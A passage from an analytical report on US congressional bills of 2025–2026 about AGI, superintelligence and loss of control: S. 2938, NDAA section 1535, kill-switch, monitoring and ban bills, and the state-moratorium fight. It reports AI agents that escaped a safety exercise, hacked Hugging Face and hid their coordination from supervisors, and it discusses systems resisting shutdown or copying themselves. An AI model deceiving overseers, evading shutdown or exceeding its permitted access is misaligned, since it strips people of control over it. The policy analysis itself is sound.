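6. If the company breaks these rules, it owes at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill doesn't specify who would impose the fine, how the company could contest it, or whether there is a maximum.

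The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which Biometric Update thought was enough to hurt even the largest companies. It would hurt a small laboratory, but a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day and might decide that an early release was worth a fine of $1 million a day. Such a company would be deterred only if it expected a court or an official to set the fine well above the minimum.

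The bill leaves many of its open questions for Congress to decide. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update the recommendation at least once a year. If setting up the programme took the full 90 days, that would leave 270 days to test models and design a regulator, and the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. The plan would have to cover what the tests showed about scheming, self-replication and the automation of AI research. It would also recommend standards and licensing rules, and propose ways to continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing.

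Two clauses use the language of extinction risk. One directs the programme to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, exceed human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". The other, on the permanent plan, calls for an assessment of "existential risks to humanity" and for options if testing reveals an imminent danger.

The department would also have to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill would not let the department nationalise anything.

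The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bar on deployment has no end date, but it would presumably have little effect once there was no programme to join.

### What the sponsors told the public

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presents the bill quite differently. Its opening describes a programme to track concerns about "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections". Hawley says that Congress must not put AI ahead of these. Blumenthal cites "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties" and complains that companies have rushed unsafe products to market.

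| Subject | In the bill | In the release's opening and the senators' quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and scheming | Both defined at length; both count as adverse incidents | Absent |
| Superintelligence and existential risk | Defined or named; the department must assess both | Absent |
| National security | In the preamble; weaponisation is an adverse incident | Opening and Hawley |
| Critical infrastructure | Threats count as an adverse incident | Blumenthal |
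| Civil liberties | In the preamble; erosion counts as an adverse incident | Opening and both senators |
| Jobs | In the preamble; harm to labour markets counts as an adverse incident | Opening and both senators |

The release was not misleading, since everything in it corresponds to something in the bill, and the sponsors did not hide the bill's other aims. A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) gave "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" as its examples of what the programme would study. But the senators talked about jobs and freedoms in the statements most likely to reach voters. Hawley did the same on X, writing that he was introducing the bill "to ensure AI works for Americans, not the other way around".

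This difference in emphasis is good evidence that whoever wrote those clauses knew the loss-of-control argument well and thought it belonged in law. Worries about jobs or civil liberties would not lead anyone to define scheming, or to ask whether a model can automate AI research. The difference is also fair evidence that the sponsors, or their press staff, expected the argument to sell the bill poorly. The press coverage suggests that the choice of emphasis mattered. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the dangers as national security, public safety and civil liberties, and did not mention superintelligence. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* went through the bill's definitions and listed loss of control first.

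The bill's text is weaker evidence of what Hawley believed, because senators' staff write most bills. On 30 September 2026, a year and a day after introducing the bill, he told a Senate hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). He wanted to hold companies responsible "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". His doubt is compatible with the bill, which would have the government gather evidence on the question. His sponsorship therefore shows that he thought the danger worth a compulsory investigation, but not that advocates had convinced him it was real.

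### Where the bill came from

Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed stronger regulation in September 2023, in a one-page framework for AI legislation. It called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a licence, developers would have needed programmes for managing risks, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents. The framework also covered legal liability, exports to adversaries, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

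S. 2938 keeps the testing from the senators' earlier proposal but drops the licensing requirement. It requires the energy secretary only to consider licensing when recommending permanent oversight, and it gives the independent body's role to an existing department. These changes may reflect what Republicans would accept in 2025, though the senators did not give that reason in the launch materials.

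The framework followed hearings by a Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified under oath at a public hearing on 25 July 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023), where Blumenthal warned about a device that could run out of control. Bengio and Russell, who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, had therefore reached both senators long before the 2025 campaign.

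The idea of compulsory testing therefore didn't come from that campaign. If the campaign influenced the 2025 bill at all, it more likely influenced what the bill added: the definitions of superintelligence and scheming, the assessment of existential threats, and the mention of nationalisation. Even those additions could have come from the 2023 hearings, Anthropic's published experiments, or a well-read staff member.

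No advocacy group is documented as having helped draft the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it at its launch, but MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, does not say who wrote it. Jason Green-Lowe claimed that three congressional offices accepted edits from the Center for AI Policy, but he did not name the offices, so his claim does not show whether the Center worked on this bill. The Center's own model bill relied on private auditors and let a government office block a release, and S. 2938 does neither. Advocates may still have helped with the drafting, because groups that help write a bill often keep quiet about it and their lobbying reports would not reveal it.

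### Support and criticism

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from its technical governance team, called the bill "an exciting step". The author, who was giving personal views, liked the bill's compulsory disclosure, its attention to scheming and loss of control, and its deadline for a permanent plan. The author also thought the mention of nationalisation showed that the drafters were taking superintelligence seriously.

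This was generous from an organisation that wants an international halt, and the post acknowledges that the bill would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence. It criticises the bill for two omissions. The permanent plan need not explain how the United States would ensure that other countries were not building superintelligence. Companies would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally, although a superintelligent system could be dangerous before its release.

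The second criticism is mostly right. The definition of a covered developer might let the secretary ask for material during training, as the first step of the example suggests, but developers would not have to disclose anything unless asked, and the bar on deployment does not cover internal use. In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, this looked like a serious gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders that it had signed with the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and others. The coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. It wanted models examined before deployment "both internally and externally", and it asked for binding safety standards set by the government, which S. 2938 would only have recommended.

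Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a more cautious case when the bill came out. He argued that if Silicon Valley was right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress had to get serious about oversight that protected national security, families and the workforce. This argument relies only on companies' own claims about AI, so it could appeal to a member who had never accepted the case for extinction risk.

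In *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, the libertarian magazine Reason attacked both the bill and the AI LEAD Act, a liability bill that Hawley introduced the same week. It argued that both would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping America ahead. It also considered the fear of imminent mass job losses overblown. This second point is a better answer to the senators' press release, which promoted the bill as a defence of jobs, than to the bill itself, since the case for testing a model for scheming doesn't depend on how many people it puts out of work.

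The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet and gives nobody the power to refuse approval. Nextgov, however, reported that a model would have to meet required safety criteria. Reason described the process as "testing and approval before deployment" and quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

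Ball's worry is still partly justified in practice. The secretary would decide what material was necessary, could keep asking for more, and could treat a company as barred from releasing its model until it supplied that material. A hostile secretary might delay a release for months, and the company's only obvious remedy would be to sue. A deadline for the department would solve most of this problem. Without one, the bill is too open-ended for people who fear arbitrary delay, and it is also too weak for people who want dangerous models kept off the market.

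Supporters and critics both saw the bill as a step toward AI regulation. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on security legislation, noted that the bill gave the department no formal regulatory power but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was bound to grow into an active one. The MIRI post expressed hope for a similar outcome and listed a precedent for imposing costs on AI development among the bill's benefits. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the US should eventually have a regulator for frontier models, rather than about the paperwork in S. 2938.

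Biometric Update raised a more practical problem: S. 2938 would give Congress yearly updates but has no standing system for reporting incidents, although the 2023 framework had asked for one. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had argued that testing before release is important but cannot reveal every risk, so governments also need reports of what goes wrong afterwards. Biometric Update also expected the choice of the Department of Energy to be contentious. The department has powerful supercomputers and long experience of classified research, which suits tests involving weapons, but it is not an obvious place to judge harm to civil liberties. The bill doesn't mention the Commerce Department's CAISI, so CAISI and the Department of Energy could end up doing the same work.

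### Cosponsors, committee and prospects

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. Neither sponsor sits on the committee, and no other senator cosponsored the bill for almost six months. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became the second cosponsor on 19 March 2026, according to the bill-tracking website PolicyRisk.

A day earlier, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, had announced a much larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It included an Energy Department programme that had the same name as the one in S. 2938 and would study, for example, loss of control and weaponisation. Six months before, at the committee's hearing on the AI Action Plan, Blackburn had spoken about songwriters' copyright. Her draft places the evaluation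 programme under "Protecting Communities", beside protection from higher electricity bills and reports on layoffs.

Her support shows that a Republican could back the programme while staying loyal to Trump and favouring a single federal rulebook. It is weaker evidence that she feared losing control of AI, because the programme was a small part of a draft mainly about children, creators and political bias.

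Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that Blackburn, as a subcommittee chair, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but predicted industry opposition. The committee did not take it up that spring. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the referral of 29 September 2025 as the latest action. Of the committee's 28 members, only Blackburn had cosponsored the bill.

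The sponsors tried again in September 2026, during the alarm over rogue agents and warnings from AI companies' staff. They wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This time they led with the danger of losing control of AI. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the harm such systems could do to computer networks, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The public argument for the bill was now much closer to its text, although the senators were still talking about hacking rather than extinction.

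They introduced the bill when AI was getting a great deal of attention, but its prospects were poor. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and Trump had just dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Broader Senate negotiations on AI safety also faltered. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

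Hawley was meanwhile working on a different remedy. In October he and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that their agents could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Hawley argued that liability would give companies every incentive to keep their products safe. Liability works for a hospital whose computers go down, because the hospital can sue, but not for the catastrophe that the advocates fear most, because there might be nobody left to bring a case. That is the strongest reason to test systems beforehand.

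The idea of an Energy Department programme outlasted the push for S. 2938. In the House, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program, also lasting seven years, in a bill that the AI Policy Network endorsed. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the programme would cover only companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. It would test for nuclear dangers, including deceptive behaviour by a model, and would protect trade secrets, which S. 2938 does not. The two proposals are closely similar, but Maloy and Jacobs may have developed theirs independently.

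The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That should help Blumenthal more than Hawley. John Hickenlooper, who asked about the science of evaluation at the 2025 hearing, now listed robust third-party evaluations among his priorities. Even Cruz hoped that the parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). S. 2938 will lapse in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

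## Other bills on AGI and superintelligence

Members of Congress other than Hawley and Blumenthal also proposed measures on AGI in 2025, and one of those measures became law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill alone would be poor evidence that the argument about loss of control had spread, because it could be the work of two unusual senators. More bills followed in 2026, but by then legislators had new reasons to worry about AI.

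### A bill from before the campaign

In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican about to retire, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act with several colleagues, including Angus King of Maine and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire. The bill, officially titled *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created that office in the Commerce Department. The sponsors wanted to keep people from using AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

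Romney's bill is a useful baseline because it was bipartisan, dealt with catastrophes, and came before the 2025 campaign. Senators could evidently want a federal AI safety office without believing that an AI system might escape its makers' control. A later bill is therefore evidence of the advocates' influence only if it addresses risks beyond misuse.

### AGI in the defence bill for 2026

At the June 2025 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. It is unclear whether he introduced it, so it counts only as a stated intention.

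Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced S. 2604 on 31 July 2025, published as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). The bill would have had senior Pentagon officials study which technologies might lead to AGI and how close America's adversaries were to building it. The officials would also have written a strategy for adopting and funding AGI, and planned defences against an enemy's AGI. The bill mentions "ethical and policy guardrails" but does not specify what they should prevent. Rounds treated AGI as something the United States should want, and its use by an adversary as the main danger.

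Congress put a revised version into the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The full wording is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the committee | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
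| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse |
| Human override of AI | Absent | The committee must assess how AI affects it |
| Report to Congress | Due 31 January 2027 | Due 31 January 2027 |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The policy must cover how the Pentagon would evaluate, adopt and govern such systems and reduce their risks. Its guardrails are meant "to maintain, to the extent practical, appropriate human decision making". The committee must also assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" by technical or other means.

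The override clause is the closest Congress came in 2025 to a law about loss of control. It is less striking in context, as part of an assessment of how AI might affect commanders in the field. A commander needs to be able to stop a system that has chosen the wrong target, whether or not the system would ever resist. Section 1535 doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, and it places no duty on any AI company. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out that the statute doesn't define AGI. The missing definition does little harm when the statute only sets up a planning committee, but it would be a serious fault in a ban or licensing law.

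Americans for Responsible Innovation included section 1535 in its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, but claimed to have helped save section 1533, on assessing AI models, during the final negotiations. LawAI, a legal research institute, counted the committee in section 1535 among the provisions that mattered most for government oversight of secure AI. Neither account shows that anyone who feared extinction wrote section 1535.

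The vote on the NDAA does not show what members thought of section 1535, which sets up the Pentagon's steering committee on AGI. House and Senate negotiators released their compromise text in early December, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) singled out the committee from an enormous bill that also authorises the armed forces' budget. A member could vote for the bill without knowing that the section existed. The section does show that planning for AGI had become respectable enough to survive negotiations between the chambers, a real change from the congressional reports that had dismissed existential risk in footnotes. But it is about preparing the Pentagon for AGI, and members who wanted to win a race to AGI had every reason to support it.

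S. 2938 appears to have been the only 2025 bill that would have imposed duties on AI companies because people might lose control of the companies' systems.

### Proposals from the first half of 2026

On 25 March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would impose a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. The findings that precede its legal provisions quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out. They also quote the demand for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" in the Future of Life Institute's October statement, and the question in the institute's 2023 letter of whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

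Still, most of the bill concerns issues other than extinction. Its findings list warnings or plans from ten people. Six are about machines replacing workers, and only Hinton's gives a numerical estimate of extinction risk. The moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws with three aims, and most of the conditions in them do not depend on concern about superintelligence. The government would have to approve AI products before release to ensure that they did not threaten jobs, rights or "the future of humanity". Workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and they would have to create union jobs.

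ControlAI does not support Sanders's remedy. Sanders accepted the advocates' warning and linked it to a cause that people worried about power bills already supported.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI task force, took a very different approach. On 4 June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose first title deals with frontier AI. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would override some state laws, and the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies.

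In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026) lists what is probably the same bill, which the House referred to its energy and science committees on 23 July.

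Obernolte sponsored compulsory audits, although he had said in 2024 that more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were really dangerous. The Center for AI Policy had also asked for compulsory audits, after giving up on a global moratorium. This is weak evidence of influence, because auditing is a standard way to regulate a complicated industry and the Center had closed a year earlier. A member could also support audits solely out of concern about hacking or biological weapons.

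Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is better evidence that the argument lasted. Moran, the Texas Republican who at the June 2025 hearing had described AI systems writing their own rules, introduced the bill in late June 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Companies would have to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents within seven days, and the department would have to tell Congress about the worst within 48 hours. Reportable incidents include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. A few weeks after the bill was introduced, an AI system publicly did what Moran wanted companies to report.

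### The July attack and the bills that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to Axios, the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors.

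A year earlier, Jack Clark could tell Congress that nobody had seen a model attempt blackmail outside a test, and critics could describe loss of control as speculation about machines that did not exist. After July, a member who had never met an advocate could read about AI systems deceiving their supervisors and damaging another company. The attack is therefore an obvious alternative to advocacy as an explanation for every bill that came after it.

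Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to use that ability on a system capable of catastrophic harm.

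Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* reports that the bill targets companies with $500 million in revenue, or models that use $100 million of computing power. It puts the maximum fine at $20 million a day, while the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts it at $20 million per violation. A 30-day violation could cost a company $600 million by the first account and perhaps only $20 million by the second.

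The kill switch only partly addresses the extinction argument. It would help against a system that misbehaves on its developer's own computers, but the system that MIRI fears would have a reason to prevent its shutdown and might have copied itself elsewhere before anyone used the switch. Even so, ControlAI, the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

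The next month George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. The sponsors argue that the largest laboratories increasingly use AI to run experiments and write code, and that the public does not always see their most advanced systems (Rep. George Whitesides's office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). AI research done by AI also drives the plot of *AI 2027*. But the sponsors also cited the July attack, and by 2026 it was widely known that AI companies were using AI to build AI, so the sponsors need not have got the idea from the story.

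### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place.

Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, a system would count as superintelligent if it passed either of two tests. A system passes the first test if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It passes the second if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

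The first test is broad and, like the definition in S. 2938, covers much of what researchers would call AGI. A prosecutor might argue that it covers models already on sale. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower version, under which a system must exceed people across most domains. Whether a system must "match" or "exceed" people determines how much of the industry the ban would close.

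The second test depends on a system's capabilities, so a prosecutor would not need to prove that the system had harmful goals. This suits people who warn of extinction, because they argue that nobody can reliably tell what a system's goals are. But the test is hard to apply. Conclusive proof that a system can overthrow a government would come too late, so officials would have to infer the danger from smaller abilities.

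Casar's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" seems to serve this purpose. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with these traits, which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify their own functions. Deception is an awkward criterion because existing models sometimes lie to users. Unless the bill distinguishes a chatbot's falsehoods from a system's efforts to mislead its supervisors, the ban could cover products that nobody considers superintelligent.

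The pause needs its own definition of advanced AI, and the sponsors' summary gives no compute threshold. Even a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, would not have covered DeepSeek-R1.

Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing the system to the public. S. 2938 gives no official that power of approval. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. The sponsors compared these penalties with those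 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory US pause without such an agreement. The objection is serious because even MIRI expects a US pause without China to gain very little time. Sanders and Casar would start the pause before negotiating. That could encourage other governments to follow, or it could let foreign companies catch up.

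The bill's supporters included employees of AI companies. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach".

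The ban had poor prospects in a Republican Congress. Its sponsors said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even then, Trump could veto it. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He also wanted American documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" sounded fake, so counting how often politicians use the word would now be a very bad way to measure concern.

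The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 compare as follows:

| Measure | Sponsors | Trigger | Is loss of control named? | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604, July 2025 | Rounds (R) | None; applies to the Pentagon | No | None | Revised version became section 1535 |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 10^26 operations | Yes | At least $1 million a day | In committee |
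| NDAA section 1535, December 2025 | Part of the defence bill | None; applies to the Pentagon | Only human override | None | Law |
| Data-centre moratorium, March 2026 | Sanders (I) | Building or upgrading an AI data centre | In the findings | Possible loss of future permits | In committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 | Moran (R) | A dangerous incident | Yes, as evading oversight | Unclear | Introduced |
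| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | $500 million in revenue or $100 million of computing | Yes, through shutdown rules | Fines of up to $20 million | Introduced |
| Frontier audit bill, July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Being a large frontier developer | Unclear | Unclear | Probably in committee |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, August 2026 | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | AI that can do AI research | Superintelligence is named | Unclear | Introduced |
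| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Either test of superintelligence | Yes | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced |

### Whether the 2025 campaign had a delayed effect

The best evidence for a delayed effect is Sanders's data-centre bill, which quoted the October statement's central demand five months after the statement appeared and almost four months before the attack on Hugging Face. Six months after that bill, Sanders made the same demand the main provision of a new one. The new bill is stricter than the statement because its ban is permanent, while the statement would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied.

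The form of the ban also suggests that advocates influenced it. A hacking incident would more naturally lead legislators to demand better security, liability for damage, or a kill switch than a worldwide prohibition on machines more capable than people. Advocates had spent a year asking for that prohibition, so the proposal was ready when a senator wanted something drastic.

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, may also have contributed. It too covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the defined level, and its definition of superintelligence is also based on matching or exceeding human cognitive performance. Sanders and Casar dropped its requirement that a system meet three conditions at once, but the close resemblance suggests that their drafters started from its text.

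The timing of the other bills is the main evidence against a delayed effect. The kill switch bill, the monitoring bill and the ban all came within about ten weeks of the July attack, and their sponsors cited AI systems that had escaped control. When an interviewer asked Casar about the ban, he began with the "breaking news" that companies' models had defied human orders (Grabien). Common Dreams presented the ban as a response to lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI bills, also citing the escaped agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

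AI company leaders also gave legislators political cover. By the time Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for more government oversight. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September, nine days after Sanders and Casar announced the ban, but company heads had been saying similar things for months. Quoting them may be more useful to Sanders, who distrusts billionaires, than quoting their critics. His March bill quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, and four of the six entries on its list of calls for regulation or a pause come from heads of AI companies.

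Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that British legislators were also seeking a ban, amid growing fear of systems escaping human control. Comparison with Britain does not separate the effect of the incidents from that of the lobbying, because British legislators had read about the same incidents and ControlAI had been lobbying them for longer than it had lobbied Congress.

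Crediting 2025 advocacy is also difficult because advocates kept briefing and lobbying members in 2026. An advocate who persuaded a member in May 2026 had some influence, but it would be a mistake to count that as a late result of the 2025 campaign.

On this evidence, the 2025 campaign probably had more influence on what Sanders proposed than on how many members wanted to act. Without the July attack, the 2026 record might have consisted of a data-centre moratorium mostly about jobs and electricity, a draft on audits, and Moran's reporting bill. Of these, only Moran's bill was mainly about noticing when an AI system escapes human control, and he had heard both an advocate and an AI company describe that danger at the same hearing.

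## The 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws

S. 2938 never reached a vote, so the closest thing to a test of how senators would vote on regulating AI came on the morning of 1 July 2025, when they voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. AI safety groups had urged them to drop it, but senators gave reasons other than fear of losing control of AI, and more than 40 of the 99 had raised no known objection to the moratorium before that night. The vote therefore does not show that nearly the whole Senate had reached the fourth level of uptake, voting for the argument.

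### The House text

According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the idea seems to have come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. A year later, House Republicans put a version of it into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* reported that House Energy and Commerce Committee staff published the wording on 11 May 2025, two days before the committee was due to consider it.

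The original clause, quoted in Hung (2026), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". This would have suspended laws that states had already passed as well as stopping new ones. The words "automated decision systems" also extended the clause to software far simpler than a frontier model. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that it would override more than 200 state laws.

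Congress often overrides state law, but it normally puts a federal rule in its place, as it did for trucking in 1994. The moratorium included no such rule. Jay Obernolte, one of its main supporters in the House, had said in February that Congress "can't preempt something with nothing".

Before the House voted, the bill's managers reworded the clause to cover state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce, and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The vote does not show what members thought of the moratorium, which took up about two pages of a 940-page bill on taxes and spending. At least one member who voted for the bill did not know the moratorium was in it.

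### The Senate version and the broadband money

Senate Republicans took up the bill under budget reconciliation, where the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about policy rather than the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, judges whether a provision complies. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would almost certainly have failed that test.

Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them, and required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted the money. Supporters now called the moratorium a "temporary pause".

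On the weekend of 21 June, the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the moratorium complied with Senate rules, although Senator John Cornyn and Vice President Vance had both predicted that it would not survive. Jason Van Beek, who was a senior Senate aide for two decades before joining the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete he had "never seen that before".

The parliamentarian had not settled how much money states could lose by keeping their AI laws. The text might have let the Commerce Department withhold all of the broadband programme's existing $42.5 billion from those states, though Cruz said he meant only the new $500 million. Opponents publicised the larger figure, which brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). She reopened the question on 26 June. The revised text put a state's share of the $42.5 billion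 at risk only if the state took some of the new money.

This revision made the moratorium much less of a threat to laws on frontier models. A state could now keep its AI laws by turning down its share of the new money, an average of $10 million per state. Transformer pointed out that California and New York might think regulation was worth the cost. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which would require developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks. Poorer and more rural states would have found the money harder to refuse. Montana and New York were due similar sums from the existing programme, but these equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's.

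### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic in the Senate. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices, and she had spent years on a federal bill on children's online safety. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a deal.

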